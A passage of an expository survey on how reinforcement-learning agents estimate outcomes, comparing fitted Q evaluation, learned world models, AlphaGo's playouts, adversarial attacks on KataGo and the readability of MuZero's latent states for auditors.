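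Suppose three courier policies deliver 80%, 70% and 50% of parcels, but their estimated delivery rates are 60%, 65% and 30%. The average absolute error is 15 percentage points. The estimates swap the top two policies, which gives a rank correlation of 0.5. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate means 70% of parcels arrive instead of 80%, so Regret@1 is 10 percentage points.

### The 2021 results

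In *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2021), Zhang, Paine and colleagues tested two kinds of world model on the nine RL Unplugged tasks. The ordinary kind, a feedforward model, predicts all parts of the next state at once and treats their errors as independent, so it can predict impossible combinations. For example, if a walking robot will have either its left foot or its right foot forward, the model may predict that both are forward. An autoregressive model predicts one quantity at a time and takes the earlier predictions into account, so once it has predicted that the left foot is forward, it can predict that the right foot is back.

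The researchers compared both models with two versions of FQE, one that predicts the average return and one that predicts a distribution of returns and then averages it. Based on medians across the nine tasks, the feedforward model did worse than distributional FQE on all three measures, and the autoregressive model did better than every other method.

Results varied widely between tasks, which the medians don't show. On a task where a simulated finger turns an object, FQE's rank correlation was 0.94, compared with 0.57 for the autoregressive model and 0.08 for the feedforward one. On a swimming fish, the autoregressive model reached 0.96 and FQE 0.59. When a robot arm had to insert a ball, the autoregressive model's rank correlation was negative, meaning it tended to rank worse policies above better ones. Yet it had predicted single steps of unseen data better than the feedforward model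 on every task, including this one.

On the simulated cheetah-running task, the autoregressive model and FQE ranked policies about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.74 and 0.67. However, the average error was 4.6 for the autoregressive model and 36.5 for FQE. Either would have been a reasonable guide to which policy was better, but only the autoregressive model gave a usable estimate of how well each would perform.

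The choice between versions of FQE mattered as much as the choice between FQE and a world model. On a running humanoid, the distributional version reached a rank correlation of 0.74 and the other −0.02. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) suggests one possible reason. It compares the two approaches on a toy problem in which rewards are occasionally extreme. In all 400 trials, a network that learned the distribution estimated the average to within 0.2. Ordinary squared-error regression, which a few extreme rewards can dominate, often missed by more.

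Zhang and colleagues also tested whether one-step accuracy predicts how well a world model evaluates policies. They trained 96 models on each of four tasks. Greater accuracy generally went with better evaluations among models that predicted single steps well, but was only weakly related to evaluation quality among the less accurate models.

They also note a practical advantage of world models. FQE's targets depend on the policy, so developers must train a new network for each policy they evaluate. A world model describes only the environment, so they can train it once and run every policy in it. This also makes auditing easier, because fixing a fault in the world model fixes it for every policy, whereas checking one FQE network tells developers little about the next.

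### Better world models since 2021

Later work on the benchmark has mostly improved the rollouts. In *Variational Latent Branching Model for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023) reported that autoregressive models tend to underestimate the best policies by a wide margin. They suggest this happens because the logs came from weaker policies and contain few of the states that the best policies visit. Their own model, which generates rollouts in latent states, matched or beat the previous best rank correlation on 31 of 32 tasks, but matched or beat the previous best absolute error on only 15. The FQE results in this comparison came from the 2021 benchmark, so the world models had two more years of development.

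The latent model also decodes each latent state into a readable one, which the policy uses to pick its next action. But the model predicts the reward directly from the latent state, so an auditor who reads only the decoded states could miss information the model used for that prediction.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments*, tried to fill the gaps in a log with experience from other robots. They trained a model on more than a million recorded episodes from 80 environments, then trained it further on one log at a time from three new environments. The model infers what each sensor reading means from up to 20 recent steps. To evaluate a policy, the researchers averaged about 1,000 rollouts of 2,000 steps each.

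Over 15 logs, this model had the lowest average error and the highest average rank correlation of all the methods Yin and colleagues compared, including FQE. Its regret was slightly worse than the best method's. They attribute this to a design choice that prevents the model from predicting a reward outside the range in its training data, which is a handicap when the best policy outperforms everything in the log. The broad training did not always help. On a walking robot with a log from an expert policy, it raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.94, but on a hopping robot with a log from a policy of middling skill, it lowered the correlation from 0.81 to 0.31. It also made an ordinary feedforward model worse overall.

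*STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025) makes rollouts with fewer links. It uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a realistic sample, in this case a short stretch of behaviour from a given state. As the model removes the noise, the method steers the sample towards actions the new policy would choose and away from those typical of the logged policy. The last state of each stretch becomes the start of the next. Stretches of eight steps worked best, so a rollout of 768 steps needs only 96 links.

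The researchers compared this method with FQE and an ordinary one-step world model in five environments. The stitched rollouts had the highest rank correlation in four and were a close second in the fifth. FQE ranked policies better than the one-step model in the two simplest environments, a pendulum (0.89 against 0.84) and a two-link swinging arm (0.75 against 0.53). But the one-step model had a much smaller error on the arm.

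They also varied the length of the episodes on the hopping robot, from 128 to 1,000 steps. The one-step model was more accurate than FQE at every length, but its lead shrank from 1.43 to 0.55 on the paper's logarithmic scale of error. Errors grew for all methods, partly because longer episodes have larger returns, but the one-step model's errors grew by a larger factor than FQE's, which shows the effect of compounding error.

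Goli and colleagues acknowledge two problems that affect auditing. If the new policy often takes actions that the logged policy never took, the method may generate physically impossible behaviour. And people may struggle to judge whether a generated episode is realistic when the state is complex or only partly visible.

### Where fitted Q evaluation wins

The results in *DT²* (Amad and van der Schaar, 2026) are much more favourable to FQE. The paper studies digital twins, which are virtual models of real systems used to compare possible decisions. For each of six simulated control tasks, the researchers saved six versions of a policy at different stages of training and tested how well each method ranked them. FQE ranked the policies better than an ordinarily trained simulator in three tasks and worse in the other three. The largest gap was on a four-legged robot called Ant, where FQE scored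 0.94 and the simulator −0.09. The simulator also had an advantage, because the researchers reported the best of five network designs for each task.

Amad and van der Schaar collected their log by running every candidate policy, so it contained examples of each one's behavior. In Goli and colleagues' robot tests, by contrast, the log came from a policy of middling skill, and the candidates could behave very differently from it. The table gives the rank correlations for the three robots that appear in both papers.

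| Robot | FQE, log from another policy (Goli and colleagues) | One-step model, same log | FQE, log from the candidates (Amad and van der Schaar) | Ordinary simulator, same log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Walker | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Half-cheetah | −0.03 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.48 |

Both methods did better when the log covered the candidates, but FQE improved far more. This fits the theory, since FQE has no reliable target for actions missing from the log. The two papers also used different policies and implementations, so the table can't prove that coverage made the difference. As a rule of thumb, the results suggest that FQE is competitive only when the log includes behaviour like the new policy's.

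### Why an accurate simulator can rank policies wrongly

Amad and van der Schaar also explain how a simulator with a low one-step error can rank policies wrongly. Much as in Lee and colleagues' example, this happens because the choice between policies may depend on a small part of what the simulator learns to predict.

In one of their examples, an action *a* changes the state by *a* − *a*³, plus some noise, and a higher state earns more reward. The log contains actions from −1.5 to 1.5, and the simulator can only fit a straight line. Large actions have the most influence on the fit, and an action of 1.5 lowers the state by about 1.9, so the best line slopes downwards. But the three candidate policies use only the actions −0.58, 0 and 0.58, and in that range a larger action raises the state. The simulator with the lowest possible error therefore ranks the policies in the reverse of their true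 order.

A more flexible simulator could fit this curve, but the problem persisted with large neural networks on the six control tasks. As a proposed remedy, the developers first estimate each policy's value with FQE. They then train the simulator both to predict the logged transitions and to rank the policies in the same order as FQE does. To save computation, they cut the training rollouts short and use FQE to estimate the rest of the return.

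On average across all tasks and network designs, this raised the simulator's rank correlation from 0.45 to 0.66 and cut the regret by 54%, but it also raised the one-step error by 17%. On some tasks the simulator ranked policies better than its teacher. In a simulated cancer case with five treatment plans, the rank correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.64. For 11 policies not used in training, it rose from 0.40 to 0.50.

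Amad and van der Schaar argue that the result combines FQE's ability to rank policies well with a simulator's readability. A doctor can inspect the predicted course of a treatment, reject a simulation that violates a known medical constraint, and weigh effects that the reward leaves out.

However, the training makes it less useful to check the simulator against FQE. If developers build a simulator and an FQE network separately and the two disagree, at least one is wrong, while agreement is some evidence that both are right. A simulator trained to reproduce FQE's ranking will tend to agree with it even where FQE is mistaken. Amad and van der Schaar acknowledge that the simulator may copy FQE's errors when the log covers the candidate policies poorly. The doctor would then see a plausible course of treatment that the training had adjusted to support the wrong choice. Comparing the predicted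 steps with real patients' records could still expose the error, but only if the records include patients who received similar treatment.

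## Go: a perfect simulator beside a learned value head

The world models in the cart-pole and DOPE tests were learned, so a bad rollout estimate could come from wrong predictions about the environment. In Go, the rules determine the position after each move exactly, so a program can simulate a whole game without such errors. Developers have also trained strong value heads for Go, which makes it a good place to compare the two kinds of estimate.

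In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The result is the only reward, so the value of a position amounts to the probability of winning from it. A game lasts about 150 turns, with about 250 legal moves per turn, so no computer can try every continuation.

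### How AlphaGo scored a position

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015, used both a value head and playouts, which are rollouts under the exact rules that continue to the end of the game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how the program combined them.

AlphaGo builds a tree of possible continuations. In each pass, it follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches the edge of the tree, at a position called a leaf. It scores the leaf and adds the score to the running average of every move on the path. Later passes favour moves with high averages and moves that a policy network, trained on human games, considers likely. After thousands of passes, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most. The score of a leaf *s* is

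$$V(s)=(1-\lambda)\,v(s)+\lambda\,z$$

where *v*(*s*) is the value head's output, *z* is the result of one playout (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), and λ was 0.5.

The developers trained the value head on the results of finished games. They first used every position from a set of human games. Neighbouring positions differ by one stone but share a result, and the value head memorised the games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The developers then had a strong policy network play against itself and took one position from each of 30 million games. The error became 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the value head did about as well on both.

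The playouts had to be fast, so a much simpler policy chose the moves for both sides, mainly from small local patterns of stones. This policy took 2 microseconds per move and picked the human expert's move 24% of the time. The policy network took 3 milliseconds per move and picked the expert's move 57% of the time.

The researchers ran a tournament with five seconds per move to see what each part contributed. They rated the versions on the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games.

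| How the program scored leaves | Elo with the policy network guiding the search | Elo with a simpler guide |
|---|---|---|
| Value head and playouts | 2,890 | 2,077 |
| Playouts only | 2,416 | 1,457 |
| Value head only | 2,177 | 1,655 |

The mix won at least 95% of its games against either method alone. Which single method was stronger depended on what guided the search. Playouts did better with the policy network, winning 61% of their games against the value head, but the value head had the higher rating with the simpler guide. Playing strength also depends on how many leaves a program can score in five seconds, so the table doesn't show which estimate was more accurate.

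### An exact simulator still needs a model of the players

Silver and colleagues measured accuracy separately, by predicting the results of human expert games from positions at various stages of play. The value head was consistently more accurate than the average of 100 fast playouts. It was nearly as accurate as playouts in which the strong policy network chose the moves, and it used 15,000 times less computation. Both kinds of playout used the same perfect simulator, so the difference in their accuracy came from the policy.

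The rules determine what follows a move, but not which move a player will choose. A playout estimates the value of a position for players as weak as the playout policy. Suppose a player must save a group to win, and can save it only by finding one precise reply. A strong player always finds the reply, so the true chance of winning is close to 100%. If the playout policy finds it 30% of the time, the playouts will average 30%. Running ten thousand playouts makes this estimate more precise, but doesn't bring it closer to the true value. Playouts can also overestimate the chance of winning when the policy fails to carry out the opponent's best attack.

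Tree search corrects part of this. Inside the tree, the program chooses moves based on their results so far, so it will favour the precise reply once it has tried it often enough. The playout policy then matters only beyond the leaf. In theory, the estimates converge to the values under perfect play as the tree grows without limit.

### Why AlphaGo Zero dropped playouts

*Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how DeepMind tuned the program's settings automatically by playing versions against each other. As the value head improved from one version to the next, the tuning gave it more weight, and the team eventually abandoned playouts. When the developers let the weight vary during a game, the best settings gave more weight to the value head early on and more to playouts towards the end. This is consistent with the playout policy being weak, since it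 has fewer chances to go wrong when few moves remain.

AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, scores each leaf with the value head alone. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained one network to output both move probabilities and a value. The network learned from games the program played against itself, using a full tree search for every move. The value head was therefore trained to predict the results of games between the strongest players available, whose play no fast playout policy could imitate.

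AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The network's design and training had also changed, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of removing playouts. An intermediate version, AlphaGo Master, used the new design but kept the playouts, and reached 4,858 Elo compared with AlphaGo Zero's 5,185.

The new program still simulated moves step by step, using the exact rules to generate every position in the search tree and to score any game that ended there. Playing the network's top-ranked move at each turn, without search, gave a rating of 3,055, more than 2,000 points lower than with search. MuZero, a later system, learned a model to replace the rules.

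AlphaGo Zero simulates moves exactly, then uses a learned value to estimate the outcome from the position it reaches. Go has no discounting, so any error in that value carries through in full, however many exact steps come before it.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program with the same basic design as AlphaGo Zero, and it plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat it. The opponent trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. The opponent played Go so poorly that it lost to a novice on the research team, yet it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo playing at a superhuman setting.

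The attacker wins by making KataGo build a ring. The attacker places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that connect in a loop. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that such programs have trouble judging whether a ring is safe, and such rings are rare in normal play.

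An expert on the team analysed one typical loss. KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. The attacker started the small group on move 20 and began the encirclement on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that someone with a few months' experience might find, but it played elsewhere and lost the game.

In most of the attacker's wins, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game, then fell sharply, often one move before the capture. A correct estimate could not fail like this game after game, because a player with a 99% chance of winning should lose only about one game in a hundred. The estimates were much more accurate when KataGo played itself, so checking them on ordinary games would not have revealed the problem.

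The attacker also made mistakes because its search assumed the wrong policy. To save computation, it simulated KataGo's replies as if KataGo played without search. In five of nine examined games that the attacker lost to KataGo with a million visits per move (a visit is one pass of the tree search), it had a winning position but lost it by playing a wrong move. When the researchers let it simulate KataGo's search as well, it found the correct move in all five. Ten simulated visits were enough in two cases, while one needed 100,000.

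### What more search repaired

Giving KataGo more search lowered the attacker's win rate, but slowly. It was 100% against KataGo without search, 97.3% at 4,096 visits per move, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from 50 games each. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether more search helps KataGo evaluate the trap correctly. The expert picked ten positions from games that KataGo had lost to an earlier attacker with 1,600 visits per move, each at the last moment when it could still have won. KataGo chose a winning move in five of them with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000. More search therefore corrected most of these errors, and many users could run that much.

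The final attacker, which had trained against KataGo with up to 131,072 visits, was stronger than the earlier one and set deeper traps. In its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, KataGo's last chance came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 for the earlier attacker. The researchers then gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move. It still chose a losing move in all five.

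The exact simulator can correct the estimate only on lines that reach the capture, when the ring is removed from the board. On shorter lines, the same value head scores the leaf and rates the ring as safe. Averaging over thousands of such leaves doesn't help, because the head makes the same mistake at each one. Reaching the capture takes a lot of search. A billion visits could cover every eight-move sequence only if the search considered about 13 moves per turn, and about 250 are typically legal. Tree search doesn't try every sequence, but it relies partly on the faulty value head to choose which ones to explore. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on these attacks, one commenter suggested that the network may rate the critical moves so low that the search hardly visits them.

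### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network with only 32 visits per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved networks, it started winning again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two more. The first alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. New attackers beat all three defences with rings. The table gives the attackers' win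 rates, including one from *Beyond the Board* for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits.

| Defended program | Attacker's wins with less search | Attacker's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% at 4,096 visits | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | – | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | – | 42% at 65,536 |
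| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% at 65,536 |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the table, which needed less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won almost no games once the defender searched more. Each defence also worked well against the attacks it had trained on. But training on one kind of ring gave the networks little protection against the next, even though people find the new rings much like the old ones and no harder to defend against.

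Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. It makes this mistake although its network receives an input that marks such moves as illegal. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits against the December 2023 network, but more search weakened it faster than it weakened the ring attacks.

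The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the cause, although a much deeper transformer might still do better. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may never lose a game by misjudging the ring, since its opponent misjudges it in the same way. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers on ring positions from Wang and colleagues' games. According to Tseng and colleagues, a hybrid of this kind was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but remained vulnerable.

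### What an auditor can check in a line of play

A tree search leaves a record that Go players can read. Silver and colleagues give an example from an informal game between AlphaGo and Fan Hui. The most visited line in AlphaGo's search included a prediction of Fan Hui's next move. He played a different move, but said in his commentary after the game that he preferred the predicted one.

KataGo's mistake lies in the moves its search neglects and in the score at the end of each line it predicts. Comparing each predicted step with the logs, as the courier's engineers did, would not expose the mistake, because every position follows correctly from the moves before it. A strong player can expose it by answering KataGo's planned move with the one that traps the ring, then playing on in the simulator until the ring is captured, whatever KataGo tries. The player could not check a 99% estimate alone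 this way, because it contains no moves to answer.

An auditor can still test the value head directly. Wang and colleagues changed a stone or two to open a closed ring, which left the best moves the same and changed the score little or not at all. Many versions of KataGo's network gave the two boards very different evaluations. The test takes little compute and needs no search, but someone has to suspect that the network misjudges rings before designing it.

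Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo to analyse games since 2019, but reading its lines of play did not lead them to suspect the weakness. Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited it before their attacking program did. The expert on the team was then able to learn the strategy from the program's game records alone. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

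## MuZero: rollouts in a model not trained to depict the world

In Go, a program can use the rules to generate every future position exactly. Most environments offer no such rules, so DeepMind built MuZero, which learns its own model to search in (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). MuZero matched AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules that AlphaZero had. It also set a new record for the average score on 57 Atari video games.

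MuZero simulates the future step by step, but each step is a latent state, and its training does not require these states to contain enough information to reconstruct a board or a screen. Its rollouts are therefore not necessarily easier to check than the estimates of a plain value head.

### Three learned functions

MuZero consists of three jointly trained functions. An encoder *h* turns recent observations *o* into a latent state. A transition function *g* takes a latent state and an action, and outputs a reward and the next latent state. A prediction function *f* takes a latent state and outputs a value and a policy, which assigns a probability to each action.

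$$z_0=h(o),\qquad (r_k,z_k)=g(z_{k-1},a_k),\qquad (p_k,v_k)=f(z_k)$$

During training, MuZero encodes the first observation from a stretch of a recorded game, then runs its transition function for five steps with the actions the agent actually took. Along the way, its predictions of reward, value and policy are compared with targets. The reward target is the reward the agent received. The value target is the final result in board games, and the sum of the next few rewards plus a bootstrapped estimate in Atari games. The policy target is the share of visits that a tree search gave to each action. Training reduces the sum of these three errors, which includes no term for predicting the next observation.

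The search works as in AlphaGo Zero, except that each node in the tree holds a latent state instead of a board position. Each simulation is a short rollout that ends in a value estimate. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

MuZero receives a list of legal moves only for the current position. Deeper in the tree, the search can make illegal moves or continue past the end of the game, because the transition function produces a latent state for any action. Schrittwieser and colleagues rely on the network learning to give illegal moves a low probability and to keep the predicted value constant after the game ends.

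An auditor can read the actions in each line MuZero searches, and researchers have used such plans to predict what it will do. In Go, the auditor can also replay the moves on a real board, but the resulting positions may differ from what the latent states represent.

### When two models count as the same

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) explain why such a model can work in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They start from a single bootstrapping update. Given a policy π and any function *v* that assigns numbers to states, the update is

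$$(T_\pi v)(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r+\gamma\,v(s')\,\big]$$

The policy chooses the action, and the model supplies the reward *r* and the next state *s'*. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update at every state, for every policy and function in those sets. The models don't have to predict the same next states.

Suppose the only road out of a courier's depot leads into a one-way tunnel, and a model's only mistake is to predict that it leads onto a bridge. The model correctly predicts that vans that keep driving deliver 90% of their parcels from either place. It also correctly predicts that a van that turns round on the bridge can take a better road and deliver 95%, while a van that turns round in the tunnel crashes and delivers nothing.

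For the policy of always driving on, the tunnel and the bridge both have a value of 0.90. The update at the depot is therefore 0.90 in both the model and reality, so the model is value equivalent to reality for this policy and its value function. The estimate is correct even though the model predicts the wrong journey. For the policy of turning round, the model predicts a value of 0.95, but the true value is 0. A planner that searched this model for the best policy would choose to turn round.

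Adding the second policy and its value function to the sets would rule this model out. Grimm and colleagues prove that the class of equivalent models shrinks as the sets grow, until only the true model remains. This can take many additions. For example, an environment with 100 states and four actions has 39,600 transition probabilities that can vary freely. Matching the updates for one policy and one function gives only 100 equations, one per state, so many wrong models can satisfy them.

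This freedom is useful when a model is too small to represent everything. Grimm and colleagues limited the capacity of their models in three tasks: navigating a four-room maze, catching a falling object, and balancing a pole on a cart. Policies learned from value-equivalent models generally did better than those from models trained to predict the next state, sometimes by a wide margin.

When outcomes depend on chance, a model can also give a correct value without depicting any situation that could occur. MuZero's transition function outputs exactly one latent state for each action, even if the action could turn out in several ways. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove that a model of this kind can still give correct values one step ahead. For example, if the courier's drive succeeds 60% of the time and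 the handover 80%, one latent state with a value of 0.48 can stand for the result of the drive. The real value after the drive is 0.80 if the van arrives and 0 if it doesn't, so an auditor couldn't tell from the latent state which of the two outcomes the model predicts.

Adding randomness to the model doesn't solve this if the training stays the same. MuZero's loss would then compare the value in one randomly chosen future with a target from another. This would penalise even a perfect model, just as a perfect model of a coin would be penalised whenever its flip differed from the real coin's. Voelcker and colleagues show that this favours models with too little variation, and they propose a correction.

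### How MuZero's model fares with unfamiliar actions

According to *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023), *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) showed that a simplified version of MuZero's loss limits how far a model can be from a form of value equivalence. He and colleagues tested how close trained models come. They expected the models to be less accurate for policies that had never acted during training, because MuZero learns only from actions its own policies took.

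They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They ran each learned model through a sequence of actions, summed the discounted rewards it predicted, and compared the total with the rewards the same actions earned in the real environment. This measure leaves out the value head, so it tests only the learned transitions and rewards.

For the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero over short sequences but grew with length, even within the five or ten steps used in training. A second test covered every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two tasks. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the error tended to be. The pattern held in all three tasks and seemed to grow clearer with training, possibly because the agents' choices became less varied.

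He et al. also used models saved at one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies. This limits planning, because a search can't find a better policy if the model gives that policy a low score. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because the sequences there were only five steps long.

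The search normally favours actions with a high policy prior, the probability that the prediction function gives them. To test planning directly, the researchers used what they call free search, in which every action starts with the same probability. They also replaced the value head with random rollouts in the model, so that the result depended on the model alone.

Free search in the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than in the true dynamics, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the policy prior, planning in the learned model beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than planning in the true dynamics did. It never beat the prior in Breakout.

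The policy prior therefore seems to reduce the effect of model errors as well as save time. In Cart Pole, it kept the search close to actions the agent usually takes, where the model's value errors were smaller. He et al. suggest that MuZero's success may come less from planning than from the model giving the network a richer way to represent values and policies.

The planning test was harsher than MuZero's normal use because its random rollouts ran for up to 16, 128 and 32 steps in the three tasks, well beyond the training length. MuZero would normally stop earlier and use its value head. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero up to 100 times as much search time as in training, and it still matched a search that used the exact rules. But in Atari games, the benefit of more search levelled off at around 100 simulations.

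MuZero's model is least reliable for actions the agent would hardly ever choose. This is a serious limitation for auditors, who often want to know what would have happened if the agent had done something else.

### Decoding MuZero's latent states

De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues tried to make MuZero's latent states readable in *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021). They trained MuZero on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The true state consists of the car's position and velocity. Each latent state consisted of four numbers, which the researchers projected into three dimensions to plot. The plots largely recovered the grid of positions and velocities, although they had not trained the network to represent it. The grid was bent and stretched so that states with similar values lay close together.

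The researchers then traced one successful drive twice, first by encoding every real observation, and then by encoding only the first observation and using the transition function to produce the later latent states. The two paths should have matched, but they ran through completely different regions of the latent space. The same thing happened repeatedly in other runs. So when a decoder is fitted to encoded observations and then applied to a rollout, the latent states may be unlike any it was trained on.

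The rollouts were still useful for control. All the agents kept solving the task when they received a real observation only every ten steps. A version with an extra training term that kept the two paths closer together managed with gaps of up to 200 steps, though this test used only one run of each version.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder that turns its latent states into pictures. They did this for Go on a small board, Gomoku (where the first player to get five stones in a row wins), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The decoder's errors also changed the latent states during training, so the pictures come from a modified MuZero. It played about as well as the ordinary version in most of the games.

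The decoded boards were accurate for positions typical of late training and stayed clear for a few simulated steps, but were blurry after 20. The Atari pictures were worse, especially for small moving objects. In Breakout, the decoder failed to draw the ball even with no simulated steps. The ball covers very few pixels, so leaving it out can add little to the decoder's reconstruction error. The agent still scored about 359 points while choosing its actions from the latent state alone, so that state must have contained enough information about the ball to steer the paddle.

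The Gomoku pictures show the opposite mismatch, an accurate value with an unreadable board. In one search tree, the simulation continued after Black had won, and White then completed a row of five. The decoded board was blurry because such positions never occur in real games, but the value still correctly indicated a win for Black. On average, values stayed accurate for about ten simulated steps after a game ended.

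Guei and colleagues also found that search can compensate for errors in the values. In Go, some simulated values were too high and others too low, so averaging over several steps removed much of the error. In Pong, the errors mostly had the same sign, so averaging made no difference, as with KataGo's misjudged rings. More search improved play in both board games, but performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell after thousands of simulations.

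### The decoded state and the state that matters

A decoder shows what information a latent state contains. The value head may use only part of that information, or something the decoder misses.

Liao and Cao (2026) demonstrate the difference in *The Objective Decides* with networks that predict physical systems, one of which predicts the next state of a swinging pendulum. A simple decoder could read the pendulum's energy almost perfectly from that network's internal activations. They then overwrote the decoded energy with the energy from a different state and let the network finish its prediction. The prediction changed no more than it did after a random edit of the same kind, and the correlation between the change in energy and the change in output was −0.01. When they trained a new output on the same activations to predict how high the pendulum would swing, the correlation was 0.97.

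The same information can therefore affect one output but not another. MuZero's reward, value and policy outputs all depend on its latent states, so an auditor would have to test each output separately. In Breakout, for example, the auditor could overwrite the decoded brick positions and see whether the value changes. If it doesn't, the value could still depend on the bricks, because, as Liao and Cao warn, a network may store the same information in several places. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) also found the reverse case in image networks that count objects, where some activations strongly affected the answer although a decoder could recover little from them.

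Good decoding scores are also a poor guide to how well a system plans. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares four working versions of a world model on a task of pushing an object into place. A simple decoder recovered the true state about equally well from all four, scoring 0.89 or 0.90 out of 1, but the versions' success rates on the task ranged from 49% to 93%.

One reason is that such scores usually test the encoder and not the transitions. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) added noise at each transition of an exact cart-and-pole simulator. The decoding score remained perfect while the rewards fell.

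They also tested trained systems by comparing the latent states in a rollout with those encoded from what really happened. One was TD-MPC2, whose training loss Voelcker and colleagues place in the same family as MuZero's. On the cart and pole, agreement after ten steps was 97% when TD-MPC2 received the physical state but only 30% when it learned from images, though it could still solve the task that way. The test took actions from a random process instead of the agent's own policy, so part of the error may reflect the weakness with unfamiliar actions that He and colleagues found.

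### What a designer can choose

A designer who wants readable steps can train the model from the start to reconstruct observations. This uses capacity on details that may be irrelevant to the outcome, which was a clear disadvantage for the small models of Grimm and colleagues. The disadvantage was modest in Guei and colleagues' games, but they had to give the Breakout pictures a large weight in training to make them reasonably accurate, and large weights sometimes made training unstable. Reconstruction also doesn't ensure that the predicted steps are correct. DreamerV3 trains with a decoder, and its agreement after ten steps in Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's test was 64% from images.

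Adding a decoder to a trained model leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses one to diagnose a robot-planning model. The decoder recovered the main shapes and the agent's position from predicted latent states, so it is unlikely that planning failed because the model had lost all visual information. But such a decoder can't show which parts of the picture the planner used.

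The designer can also require the value head to read only the decoded prediction. The cart-pole model in Wissmann and colleagues' study worked similarly, since its rollouts consisted of the four physical quantities. With this design, correcting a predicted state would change the estimate, as it did for the courier's engineers. However, the value head would lose any information that the decoder leaves out. In Breakout, it would have to estimate the score without knowing where the ball is.

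## Reading what an agent expects: values, belief maps and plans

MuZero's rollouts contain a latent state for every step, which researchers can try to decode. An agent with only a value head gives an outsider less to work with. Still, if the courier's value head outputs 0.90, that number came from experience of loading, driving and handing over, and an auditor might hope to get some of that experience back out. Which states does the agent expect to pass through, and which of them make the estimate high or low? ("Expect" is shorthand here. An agent expects a state if its learned estimates treat that state as likely to follow.)

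### Two good routes and one number

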